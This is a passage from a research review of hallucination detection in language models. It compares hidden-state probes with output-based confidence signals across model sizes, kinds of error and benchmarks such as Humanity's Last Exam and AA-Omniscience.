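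In an earlier study of 15 chat models, *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness on Multiple-Choice Q&A*, Plaut and colleagues (2024) also found that the token probability of a model's chosen option separated right answers from wrong ones better in more accurate models. They found no such relationship between calibration and accuracy.

That result is compatible with the falling scores for token entropy and perplexity at 70 billion parameters, because the two studies used different tests. In a multiple-choice question, the model spreads its probability over a few letters, so the probability is not split among different wordings of the same answer. Plaut and colleagues also ranked models from several families by accuracy, while Obeso and colleagues compared two models of different sizes on free-form answers. Neither study shows that token probabilities generally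 become more or less useful in stronger models.

### Models reading supplied answers

Other studies give every model the same true and false text, so only the model reading it changes. In an early example, *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark concluded that sufficiently large models linearly represent the difference between simple true and false statements, which allows a linear probe to detect it.

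The largest recent comparison, *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026), covers 25 models from five families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. It used three datasets of labelled replies. Two contain dialogue, and the third contains answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model read a reply, and probes on its hidden state at the last token predicted whether the reply was a hallucination. The researchers averaged the predictions from the five layers that did best in cross-validation on the training data.

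AUROC rose with size in every family. Models below 2 billion parameters scored between about 0.86 and 0.91, and Llama-3.1-70B came close to 0.98. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a clearer difference between the average hidden states of the two groups,

δ = μ₁ − μ₀

where μ₁ is the average for hallucinated replies and μ₀ the average for factual ones. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a detector that used only a hidden state's position along δ scored 0.834. A probe on the full hidden state scored 0.952, and removing δ from the hidden states reduced detection to chance.

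This is the best evidence that larger models are better at recognising errors in text they read, but the result may not carry over to errors that a model makes itself. In a small test with Qwen2.5-7B, Lee and colleagues derived the direction δ from supplied answers and applied it to answers the model had written. The AUROC was 0.477, slightly below chance, and the corresponding direction for the model's own answers was nearly orthogonal to δ.

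A model's own errors may still leave a signal despite that failure. The directions for the three supplied datasets were also nearly at right angles to one another, so a direction from one kind of text often fails on another. A new probe trained on the model's own answers might have worked.

Supplied answers can differ in style as well as truth, and a stronger model might be better at detecting style. Lee and colleagues tested the simplest such difference, length, which alone gave an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.61. They also found that pushing hidden states along δ made a model less truthful on multiple-choice questions, which suggests that δ reflects more than surface features.

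Two other comparisons of readers found smaller or less regular gains. The detector in *AURORA* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) calculates how one training step on an answer would change the model's weights, rather than using outputs or hidden states directly. The theory is that a false answer would move the weights in more unusual directions. A classifier then uses two summaries of that change, how unevenly it is spread and how far it rotates the weights.

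One comparison tested nine models with 0.8 to 70 billion parameters on the same labelled answers. On the dataset used for training, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on true answers and on false ones) was between 0.957 and 0.976, with no clear trend. The average over four datasets, including that one, varied more with size, but rose unevenly. In the Qwen3.5 models it went from 0.768 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.846 at 4 billion, then fell to 0.819 at 9 billion. In the Llama models it went from 0.773 at 1 billion to 0.830 at 70 billion, with a small dip at 3 billion. Scores on the training dataset were nearly perfect and left little room for a larger model to improve, which may be why size mattered only in the four-dataset average.

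Reader size made even less difference in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026). They wanted to use a small open model to check text from systems whose internals are inaccessible. Seven reader models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, each received a source document and an answer written by another model. The detector combined 18 groups of features, including how much the reader attended to the source.

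On RAGTruth, a dataset of answers by six models, the best AUROC rose from 0.825 with the smaller Qwen reader to 0.835 with the larger one, and from 0.814 to 0.837 in the Gemma family. In the Llama family, it fell from 0.824 to 0.819.

The labels in RAGTruth concern faithfulness to the source, so a reader needs little knowledge of its own. On a medical dataset, where stored knowledge should help more, the larger reader did better in all three families, by 0.006 to 0.020. The design may also hide some of the effect of size, because every detector used the score of the same separate hallucination detector and the same measure of word overlap with the source, neither of which depends on the reader.

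Singh and colleagues also give results for each generating model, so the same reader can be compared across them. With Gemma-2-9B as the reader, AUROC was 0.840 on text by Llama-2-7B, 0.843 on text by Llama-2-13B and 0.828 on text by Llama-2-70B. Qwen2.5-7B's score also dropped slightly on text by the 70B model. But both readers scored highest, at 0.849, on text by GPT-4, probably the strongest of the six generating models. These results do not support a general rule that stronger models' text is harder to check, at least when the reader has the source document.

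### What hidden states add to the output

Probes are worth the extra work only if they detect errors that output-based signals miss. In the two Llama models, the probes' advantage over these signals was greater in the larger model. The next table shows the linear probe's AUROC minus that of the best of the three output-based signals, calculated from Obeso and colleagues' results.

| Test | Lead at 8B | Lead at 70B |
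|---|---|---|
| LongFact | +0.094 | +0.153 |
| LongFact++ | +0.121 | +0.155 |
| HealthBench | +0.191 | +0.226 |
| TriviaQA | −0.020 | +0.106 |
| MATH | −0.007 | +0.071 |

On trivia, most of the change came from the output-based signals getting worse. The best of them fell by 0.096 between the two models, while the probe gained 0.031.

Roy and colleagues found the opposite, with confidence scoring higher than the probe in all five of their models with at least 410 million parameters. Their abstract gives the largest gap as 0.157, but the scores in their results table differ by at most 0.101, for Pythia-6.9B. This comparison is better evidence of how training on only 500 questions limits a probe than of how much information the hidden states contain.

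Their stronger argument for probes is that probes can run before the model writes any output. At that point, their probes reached 0.663 on Pythia-1.4B and 0.630 on Qwen2.5-7B, which is well short of reliable but could flag some questions in advance.

The Qwen3 results of Liu and colleagues fall between these two. Their distance measure beat the best output-based signal by 0.022 at 0.6 billion parameters, 0.007 at 1.7 billion and about 0.06 at both 8 and 32 billion. However, the detector partly depends on the output, because the numerator of its formula is the gap between the scores the model gives to two tokens, and those scores determine the token probabilities. The gain therefore comes from how the detector rescales and averages information mostly present in the output already.

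Comparisons like these also tend to favour probes, which are trained on labelled errors, unlike perplexity. Obeso and colleagues partly addressed this by training the Llama models on labelled examples to say whether a sentence contained a hallucination. This improved the answers only marginally, so a lack of labels does not seem to explain why asking the models did worse than probing them.

An earlier study, *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023), suggests another source of the advantage. Liu, Casper and colleagues examined cases where a probe and the model's output disagreed about whether a statement was true. In many of these cases, the probe was more accurate because it was better calibrated on uncertain answers, rather than because it was confidently right more often. Each method also did better than the other on some inputs, and combining them could improve accuracy.

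If hidden states and outputs carry overlapping information, the difference in AUROC between a probe and an output-based detector does not measure what hidden states add. The probe could have a lower AUROC and still catch errors that the output-based detector misses, or a higher one mainly because it combines the same information more efficiently. A direct test would train one classifier on several output-based signals and another on the same signals plus the hidden state, then compare them on the same statements at each model size.

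### The studies side by side

The table lists whose errors each study used and which model changed in size. "Both" means that each model read its own text.

| Study | Errors | Model that varied | Range | Result as size increased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | Own | Both | 0.8B to 52B | Models judged their own answers better |
| Obeso and colleagues, main tests | Own | Both | 8B and 70B | Probes mostly improved, and most output-based signals got worse |
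| Obeso and colleagues, all pairs of models | Own and other models' | Each separately | 7B to 70B | Larger readers did better, and larger models' text was harder |
| Roy and colleagues | Own | Both | 0.1B to 7B | No steady trend for probes, and confidence improved up to about 1.4B |
| Liu and colleagues | Own | Both | 0.6B to 32B | Improved up to 8B, then levelled off |
| Plaut and colleagues | Own | Both, ranked by accuracy | 15 chat models | Token probabilities separated right from wrong better in more accurate models |
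| Marks and Tegmark | Supplied | Reader | Several models | Truth became linearly readable in larger models |
| Lee and colleagues | Supplied | Reader | 0.5B to 70B | Probes improved in every family |
| Zhang and colleagues (*AURORA*) | Supplied | Reader | 0.8B to 70B | Flat on familiar data, uneven gains across datasets |
| Singh and colleagues | Supplied, mostly judged against a source | Reader | 0.5B to 9B | Small gains in two families and a slight loss in the third on RAGTruth |

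## Detectors tested separately on different kinds of error

Because an overall AUROC depends on the mix of errors, two groups tested detectors on one kind of error at a time. Tan and colleagues sorted wrong answers by whether the model repeats them. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sorted them by whether they depend on a learned association with the subject of the question. Both groups found that detectors perform much worse on one kind of error than on the rest. Their results are part of a wider dispute about whether probes respond to whether a statement is true or only to whether the model recalled stored information.

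### Wrong answers that a model repeats

Tan and colleagues recorded each model's answer at temperature 0 and, if it was wrong, drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. They classed the error as self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning, and as inconsistent otherwise. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion, using questions from TriviaQA and the science question set SciQ.

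Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so self-consistent errors made up a growing share of the total. This is direct evidence that easily detected errors disappear faster as models improve, which is one premise of the argument that detection becomes harder.

The number of self-consistent errors can stay steady while the errors themselves change. A larger model might correct some of the smaller model's repeated errors and start repeating a wrong answer on questions where the smaller model's wrong answers varied. Models from different families also tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. If most of these errors were common misconceptions from the web, the overlap would probably be higher,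 but it may also be low because the larger model knows more. Tan and colleagues leave the cause open.

A model can also repeat an answer without being certain of it. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 75% and the right one 25%, and each answer is a single token. Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so at T = 0.5 the wrong answer's share becomes

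0.75² / (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.90

The probability that all 15 samples agree is then 0.90¹⁵, or 21%. If the original split is 90% to 10%, the probability is 83%. The model may therefore be uncertain about some self-consistent errors even though all its samples agree, and another detector could find that uncertainty.

### How well detectors find repeated errors

Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each model and dataset, they built one set whose errors were all self-consistent and another whose errors were all inconsistent. Both sets had the same number of errors and the same number of correct answers, so neither the base rate nor the amount of training data can explain a difference in score.

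The table gives the average AUROC over the eight combinations of model and dataset, with the range in brackets.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 (0.65–0.86) | 0.56 (0.46–0.63) |
| P(True) | 0.79 (0.67–0.85) | 0.66 (0.53–0.75) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 (0.82–0.92) | 0.46 (0.36–0.54) |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.89 (0.86–0.92) | 0.75 (0.69–0.79) |
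| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.91 (0.86–0.96) | 0.81 (0.75–0.86) |

For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, semantic entropy's detection score fell from 0.88 on inconsistent errors to 0.46 on self-consistent ones, and the score of a probe trained on trivia fell from 0.91 to 0.73.

The fall in semantic entropy's AUROC follows almost entirely from how the researchers defined the two classes. If every self-consistent error has zero entropy, no error can score above a correct answer. The AUROC is then half the share of correct answers that also have zero entropy, so it cannot exceed 0.5. Two of the eight scores were slightly above 0.5, so a few of these errors must have had some entropy, perhaps because the researchers computed it from different samples.

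The other declines are more informative because they do not follow from the definition. Probes trained on the same dataset lost about 0.10 on average. Tan and colleagues conclude that a model's own hidden states may not contain enough information to detect self-consistent errors, and they got better results by adding a probe on a second model. But the single-model probes still averaged 0.81 on these errors, which is well above chance and higher than token probability or P(True) scored on inconsistent errors.

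Orgad and colleagues report lower scores for a similar class, but on a different task. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to pick out one pattern of answers from all the others. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers, and 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. The other patterns included other kinds of error as well as correct answers, so the low scores do not measure how well a probe separates repeated errors from correct answers.

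The tests by Tan and colleagues provide too little evidence to establish how model size affects detection, because they include only one pair of models from the same family, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, with a twofold difference in parameters. On self-consistent errors, the probe trained on the same dataset scored lower on the larger model, falling from 0.825 to 0.747 for science and from 0.863 to 0.851 for trivia. P(True) also scored lower on both datasets, but the scores of the probe trained on the other dataset hardly changed.

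Obeso and colleagues' trivia test allows a rough estimate for a larger model. For Llama-3.3-70B, up to 38% of the errors in that test may have been repeated in every sample, and the linear probe's overall AUROC was 0.948. That score is a weighted average over the kinds of error, and no kind can score above 1. If the share really was 38%, the probe must have scored at least

(0.948 − 0.62) / 0.38 = 0.86

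on the repeated errors. If the share was only 20%, the minimum would be 0.74. This test was easier than the one by Tan and colleagues, because it left out questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time. Even so, it is evidence against the idea that probes stop working on repeated errors at 70 billion parameters.

### Errors driven by an association with the subject

Cheang and colleagues start from an existing account of how a language model recalls a fact. Given the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of", the early layers build a representation of Obama that includes many of his attributes. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last token of the prompt. The later layers then extract the attribute that completes the prompt, which should be Honolulu.

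Obama's name also appears often near the word "Chicago" in training text, and the same process can extract that city instead. In an example from Cheang and colleagues, a model completes both "Barack Obama studied in the city of" and "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The same association produces both answers, but they count the first as true and the second as false. The first is also false, because Obama taught law in Chicago but did not study there. "Barack Obama taught law in the city of Chicago" would be a correct example.

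A model that has no information about someone called Brenda Johnston may still guess that she was born in Portland, but her name has little influence on that guess. Cheang and colleagues call this an unassociated hallucination, and the false answer about Obama's birthplace an associated one.

To sort real errors into these two classes, they blocked attention from the subject's tokens, so that the rest of the model could not use the name. They then measured how far the model's probabilities for the next token moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the distribution before the block and Q the distribution after it,

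JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The divergence is zero if nothing changes and at most ln 2, or about 0.69. To take invented probabilities, suppose that blocking Obama's name cuts the probability of "Chicago" from 80% to 10%, and that blocking Brenda Johnston's name cuts the probability of "Portland" from 10% to 8%. With all other answers grouped together, the divergence is 0.28 in the first case and below 0.001 in the second. The researchers set the threshold at the average divergence for correct answers. They labelled errors above it "associated" and the rest "unassociated".

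The experiments used Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. The 12,293 questions asked for people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's.

Associated errors were more common for well-known people. The researchers divided the subjects into three groups by monthly views of their Wikipedia pages. The table gives Llama's results for the lowest and highest groups.

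| Page views | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors | Associated share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% | 1% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% | 29% |

Even for the best-known people, most errors were unassociated. But if a stronger model has learned as much about obscure people as Llama-3-8B has about famous ones, associated errors could make up a larger share of its remaining mistakes. This extrapolates from famous subjects to stronger models, and results from two models of nearly the same size cannot test it.

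### How well detectors find associated errors

Cheang and colleagues trained detectors on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one class, and tested them on 200 of each. They repeated this with five random splits of the data. One probe used the hidden state at the subject's name, another used the attention from the last token to the name, and a third used the hidden state at the last token. They also tested the probability of the answer and the number of page views, neither of which uses hidden states.

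| AUROC | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Answer probability | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Page views | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

A measure of agreement between five sampled answers scored about 0.84 on unassociated errors and 0.62 on associated ones in both models.

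The gap would matter in practice. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe on Llama's last token caught 87% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged 7.5% of correct answers. For associated errors, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. Training a probe on a mixture of both classes also lowered its AUROC on unassociated errors from 0.9 to about 0.8.

To find out why, the researchers compared last-token hidden states at layer 25 of Llama. Those for unassociated errors were moderately similar to one another, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. Those for correct answers and for associated errors were much more spread out, at about 0.2, because each hidden state contained information about a particular person. On a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how cleanly two groups separate, unassociated errors scored 0.40 against correct answers, while associated errors scored 0.002.

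In a further experiment, they trained Llama to refuse questions it had got wrong while still answering those it had got right. After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new questions from that class. It also refused 28% of the questions that had produced associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so it did not distinguish associated errors from correct answers. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions from that class. The training made one pass through 2,000 examples, so refusal training may be able to achieve more than 33%.

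### Whether these errors leave any trace

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether its answer is true. Hidden states do still contain some information about associated errors. The probe on Llama's last token scored 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), which is weak but clearly better than chance.

A better probe might also have found more. This one read only the final layer, and the "last token" in the analysis is the last token of the prompt, before the model has produced an answer. Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal at a different layer and a different token.

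Another difficulty is that the labels come from the mechanism under study. The researchers defined associated errors as those that depend heavily on attention to the subject, and then found that these errors involve strong attention to the subject. They acknowledge this and report, as independent confirmation, that disturbing the hidden states at the name or at the last token also changed the answer. But these are the two ends of the path they had already blocked, so disturbing either end should affect any answer that depends on information travelling along it.

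The labelling method probably also favours confident errors. When a model gives one answer a probability of 80%, blocking attention can shift much more probability than when the model spreads it over many answers. If so, the near-chance score for answer probability is partly a result of how the errors were labelled, much as the definition of self-consistent errors limits how well semantic entropy can detect them. The labelling does not determine the probes' scores in the same way, so those scores are better evidence that associated errors resemble correct answers internally. A stronger test would identify associated errors from the training text, for example by counting how often a person's name appears near the wrong answer.

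Associated errors and self-consistent errors are also different classes. Agreement between samples scored 0.62 on associated errors, and it could not have scored above 0.5 if the model had repeated every one of them in every sample. A self-consistent error need not be an associated one either. For example, a model might give the same default birth date for everyone it does not know, and blocking the person's name would hardly change that answer. Neither class matches the *HACK* study's confident errors, which models made despite knowing the answer. Probes did nearly as well on those errors as on others.

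The probe scores of 0.75 to 0.86 from Tan and colleagues are therefore compatible with the 0.57 to 0.69 from Cheang and colleagues. Tan and colleagues showed that hidden states can separate many repeated errors from correct answers, although their probes might have done this partly by recognising difficult questions. In the study by Cheang and colleagues, three probes did badly on errors linked to the subject, for four kinds of question about people, but could still detect some of those errors.

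### Truth or recall

A probe learns whatever best separates the correct answers from the wrong ones in its training data. Correct answers usually come from recall, and many wrong answers are guesses, so a probe could do well by detecting recall rather than truth. Its accuracy on an ordinary test set cannot show which of the two it detects.

The page-view results support the recall explanation. For Llama's unassociated errors, the subject's popularity gave an AUROC of 0.87 without any information about the answer, compared with 0.91 to 0.93 for the probes. Much of a probe's performance on such errors could come from detecting that the model has little information about the person.

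One way to rule out this shortcut is to compare true and false answers to the same questions. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) did so in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, using Llama-2-7B and OPT-6.7B, an older open model. They had each model answer each trivia question ten times, kept the questions it got right about half the time, and trained probes on the resulting true and false statements. On questions from quiz websites left out of the training data, the probes' average accuracy was only 55% to 59%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

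The same type of probe had done much better on statements that the model did not write. On Llama-2-7B, its accuracy was 83% on an older dataset whose false statements came mostly from random substitutions, such as giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. Accuracy was 77% when the researchers chose substitutions that were plausible according to the model. The errors in the model's own answers were not self-consistent, however, since the model often answered the same questions correctly.

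Orgad and colleagues also compared answers to the same question and got a more favourable result. They drew 30 answers per question from Mistral-7B-Instruct and used a probe to choose the one most likely to be correct. This improved accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases. The questions with large gains included those where the model mostly gave the same wrong answer but gave the right one at least once.

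Some of that gain is to be expected, because the model's usual answer to these questions was wrong, so choosing another could not lower accuracy. But a random choice among the 30 samples would seldom be right when the right answer appeared only a few times. The result is hard to explain if the probe measures only how strongly the model recalls an answer, because the model gave the wrong answer more often.

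Orgad and colleagues probed the tokens of the answer itself, while Servedio and colleagues probed the last token of the whole statement. Probes at that position performed much worse in the earlier trivia test on Mistral, so the low accuracy on same-question statements may come partly from a poor choice of token.

Probes may also use more than one signal. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers removed the question and gave the model only its own answer. For some answers, the probe's prediction changed substantially, which suggests that it had depended on information passing from the question to the answer. For others, the prediction barely changed, so the answer alone was enough. This does not show that the signal in the answer alone represents truth, because an answer can look suspicious for reasons other than being false.

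*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that models could recognise the correct answers to reversed questions in a multiple-choice test even when they could not produce them. For example, the training text might name a person's mother, and the reversed question would ask for the mother's child. A model that fails to recall an answer may therefore still be able to detect a false one.

This ability still seems to depend on what the model knows. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025), models caught a larger share of false sentences where they could answer more questions correctly. But most of those sentences were not the models' own mistakes. When the researchers checked whether the models would generate the same false details, the median match was 3.17%, compared with 0.775% by chance.

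The distinction between recall and guessing may be too simple. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) compared errors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with errors on ordinary factual questions. When the model got ordinary questions wrong, the groups of internal features linked to retrieving facts were still active, but the connections between some of them were weaker. The researchers attribute the TruthfulQA errors to the model failing to check misleading premises and associations. The evidence that factual errors have several internal causes is only suggestive, because the names of the feature groups are the researchers' own interpretations.

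Some researchers now account for this limit in what they claim to detect. *D-Score* (2026) presents a detector that measures how widely a text's hidden states spread across different directions. It targets "model-internal hallucination", meaning claims that conflict with information the model represents, and the paper acknowledges that this excludes factual errors the model has no information against. This narrower goal would be compatible with either side of the dispute.

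### Probes on new data

If probes detected truth in general, a probe trained on one kind of question should also work on others. Orgad and colleagues tested this on ten datasets, including trivia, arithmetic and film reviews. Most probes had an AUROC above 0.5, the level expected by chance, on datasets they had not trained on. However, the researchers reversed the verdicts of probes that scored below 0.5, so 0.4 became 0.6, which makes chance results look better than they are. The probes also seldom beat a simple measure based on the least certain token of the answer, except when the training and test tasks needed similar skills.

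*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a probe could learn to recognise the type of task instead of hallucinations. In the RAGTruth dataset, models answer questions, summarise documents or turn structured data into text. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its responses to the structured-data task, compared with 52% for questions and 46% for summaries. A rule that flagged every structured-data response and nothing else reached an AUROC of 0.71, close to the 0.73 scored by ReDeEP, a leading detector based on the model's internal activity.

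Detectors scored close to chance when they were moved from RAGTruth to another dataset, SQuAD, with linear probes at 0.51 and ReDeEP at 0.52. Most of the errors in these tests were departures from a supplied document, so the results are only indirect evidence about a model's errors on facts it has to recall. In some of the comparisons, the linear probes were also only slightly better than chance on the task they were trained on. Their AUROC was 0.56 to 0.60 on that task, and 0.45 to 0.56 when they were moved between the three RAGTruth tasks.

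*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) found more transfer. It tested six models with up to 14 billion parameters on TruthfulQA in English and Arabic and on HalluScore, an Arabic dataset. Its detector used changes in hidden states and attention from layer to layer, along with token probabilities. The detector averaged an AUROC of 0.72 when trained and tested on the same dataset and 0.64 when the language, the dataset or both changed. Individual results ranged from 0.43 to 0.86.

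The highest of these scores, for the model Aya-23-8B on HalluScore, is less reliable than it looks. A detector trained on HalluScore itself had exactly the same F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) in every run, 0.97. It would get this score by flagging all 206 test answers if only 12 of them were correct. An AUROC based on so few correct answers is imprecise. The experiments that changed the language also rescaled the features using the test data, which a detector judging one answer at a time could not do.

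How much a probe's performance drops on new data also depends on the kind of error. When Tan and colleagues trained probes on trivia and tested them on science, or the reverse, the average AUROC fell by 0.02 on inconsistent errors and by 0.06 on self-consistent ones. The switch between datasets was mild, since both consist of short factual questions.

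## What is known about frontier models

Frontier models, the leading models of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are far stronger than the open models in the probe studies. Outsiders cannot read a frontier model's hidden states. They can feed its text to an open model and read that model's hidden states instead, as Singh and colleagues did with answers by GPT-4, but this does not show whether GPT-4's own hidden states reflected an error.

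Outsiders can observe a frontier model's outputs, including its stated confidence and whether it declines to answer. They have to rely on the developer's claims about its internal signals.

### Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions in mathematics, science and the humanities, each with a short, checkable answer. Scale AI, a data company, and the Center for AI Safety compiled it. The leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists each model's accuracy and, for nearly all of them, its calibration error. The prompt asks the model for an answer and an estimate of its confidence. Scale then groups the answers by stated confidence and computes

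calibration error = √( Σ (n_g / N) · (a_g − c_g)² )

where n_g is the number of answers in group g, N the total, a_g the group's accuracy and c_g its average stated confidence.

A model that reports 90% confidence on every question and gets 5% right has a calibration error of 85 points. If a later version gets 45% right and still reports 90% every time, the error falls to 45 points, even though the model is no better at detecting its mistakes.

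Many of the results up to May 2026 resemble those in the table, which uses Scale's figures as given in Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* and an earlier version of it. The last column adds accuracy and calibration error. A model's average stated confidence cannot be higher than this sum, because calibration error is the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy, which is never smaller than the average gap.

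| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Upper limit on average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 | 84% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 89% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79 | 87% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 83% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
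| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |

Accuracy is about ten times higher at the bottom of the table than at the top, but the limit on confidence shows no downward trend. Between GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, accuracy rose by 13 points and calibration error fell by 11, which is roughly what would have happened if stated confidence had stayed the same. Claude Opus 4.7 was slightly more accurate than Opus 4.6 but no better calibrated.

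Later results include at least one clear improvement. In late November 2026, the most accurate entry on Scale's leaderboard had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. The second-place entry had an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20, so its average stated confidence must be 67% or less. Its error is 31 points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, and accuracy cannot explain the difference because the two models are almost equally accurate.

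More accurate models are not always better calibrated, though. One entry with an accuracy of 20.3% has a calibration error of 34, lower than the leader's. In April 2025, Han, Lee and colleagues reported in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?* that these two OpenAI reasoning models had much lower calibration errors than their predecessors.

The way Scale chose the questions also affects the trend. A question with an exact answer entered the set only if several leading models of the time got it wrong. Those models and others like them were bound to look overconfident, because the selection removed the questions on which their confidence was justified. Scale did not use newer models in that selection, so some of the fall in calibration error may come from the test being less biased against them. The early results, with calibration errors above 80 and accuracy below 10%, are better evidence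 of overconfidence on questions picked to defeat such models than of hallucination in every model measured, though Scale describes them as strong evidence of the latter.

Wrong reference answers can make a model's calibration look worse than it is. Wikipedia cites an investigation by FutureHouse, a research organisation, which suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. If 10% of the reference answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly with full confidence would have a measured calibration error of 10 percentage points.

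### Answering or declining

A second benchmark records what a model does when it does not know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. The model may decline to answer. The company behind the test, Artificial Analysis, reports accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and a "hallucination rate", which is

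wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

This rate covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. A rate of 88% does not mean that 88% of its answers are false. The benchmark's headline score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, so with accuracy A and hallucination rate H,

net score = 100 × (A − (1 − A) · H).

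When the benchmark came out in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only two others scored above zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy. In April 2026, it listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%, and Grok 4.20 as the one with the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. The news article *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles and overall* noted that GPT-5.5 was also more likely than its competitors to give wrong output confidently.

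Scores had risen a long way by September 2026, when Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed GPT-6 Astra first with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 43. In October, the company removed questions that had become too easy and replaced the test with a 3,000-question version, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. At the start of November, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

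The table breaks down three models' results using the net score formula. The Gemini 3 Pro figures come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks to harder business*, an article on an earlier update to Artificial Analysis's tests. For the other two models, the company published the net score and either the accuracy or the hallucination rate, and the remaining values are calculated from those.

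| Model | Test version | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 54% | 40% | 6% | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

The two versions use different questions, so their scores are not strictly comparable. But Fable's hallucination rate barely changed between them, so the difference between the two Gemini generations is probably too large for the change of questions to explain. Gemini 3 Pro answered nearly every question, whether or not it had the answer, while Gemini 4 Carbon declined to answer more than a third.

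A model can lower its hallucination rate just by declining more questions. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the September page, at 1%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest in November, at 4%. Argon's net score was outside the top three and therefore at most 46, so it answered no more than about 48% of the questions correctly.

Gemini 4 Carbon's result is harder to explain by caution alone. It correctly answered about 93% of the questions it attempted. If it had declined questions at random, it would have been able to answer about 93% of the whole test correctly, far more than any other model. It must therefore have declined mostly questions that it would have got wrong.

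Suppose that Carbon would get 68% right, like Fable 5.1, if it had to answer every question. Declining would then prevent about 27 of its 32 errors per 100 questions and lose about 9 of its 68 correct answers. As an error detector, declining would therefore have a recall of roughly 86% at a false-positive rate of 14%. The true figures depend on Carbon's forced accuracy, which the benchmark does not measure. The refusals may also show only that the model can tell unfamiliar subjects from familiar ones, which is enough to avoid many guesses. Carbon still answered about 5% of the questions wrongly when it was free to decline.

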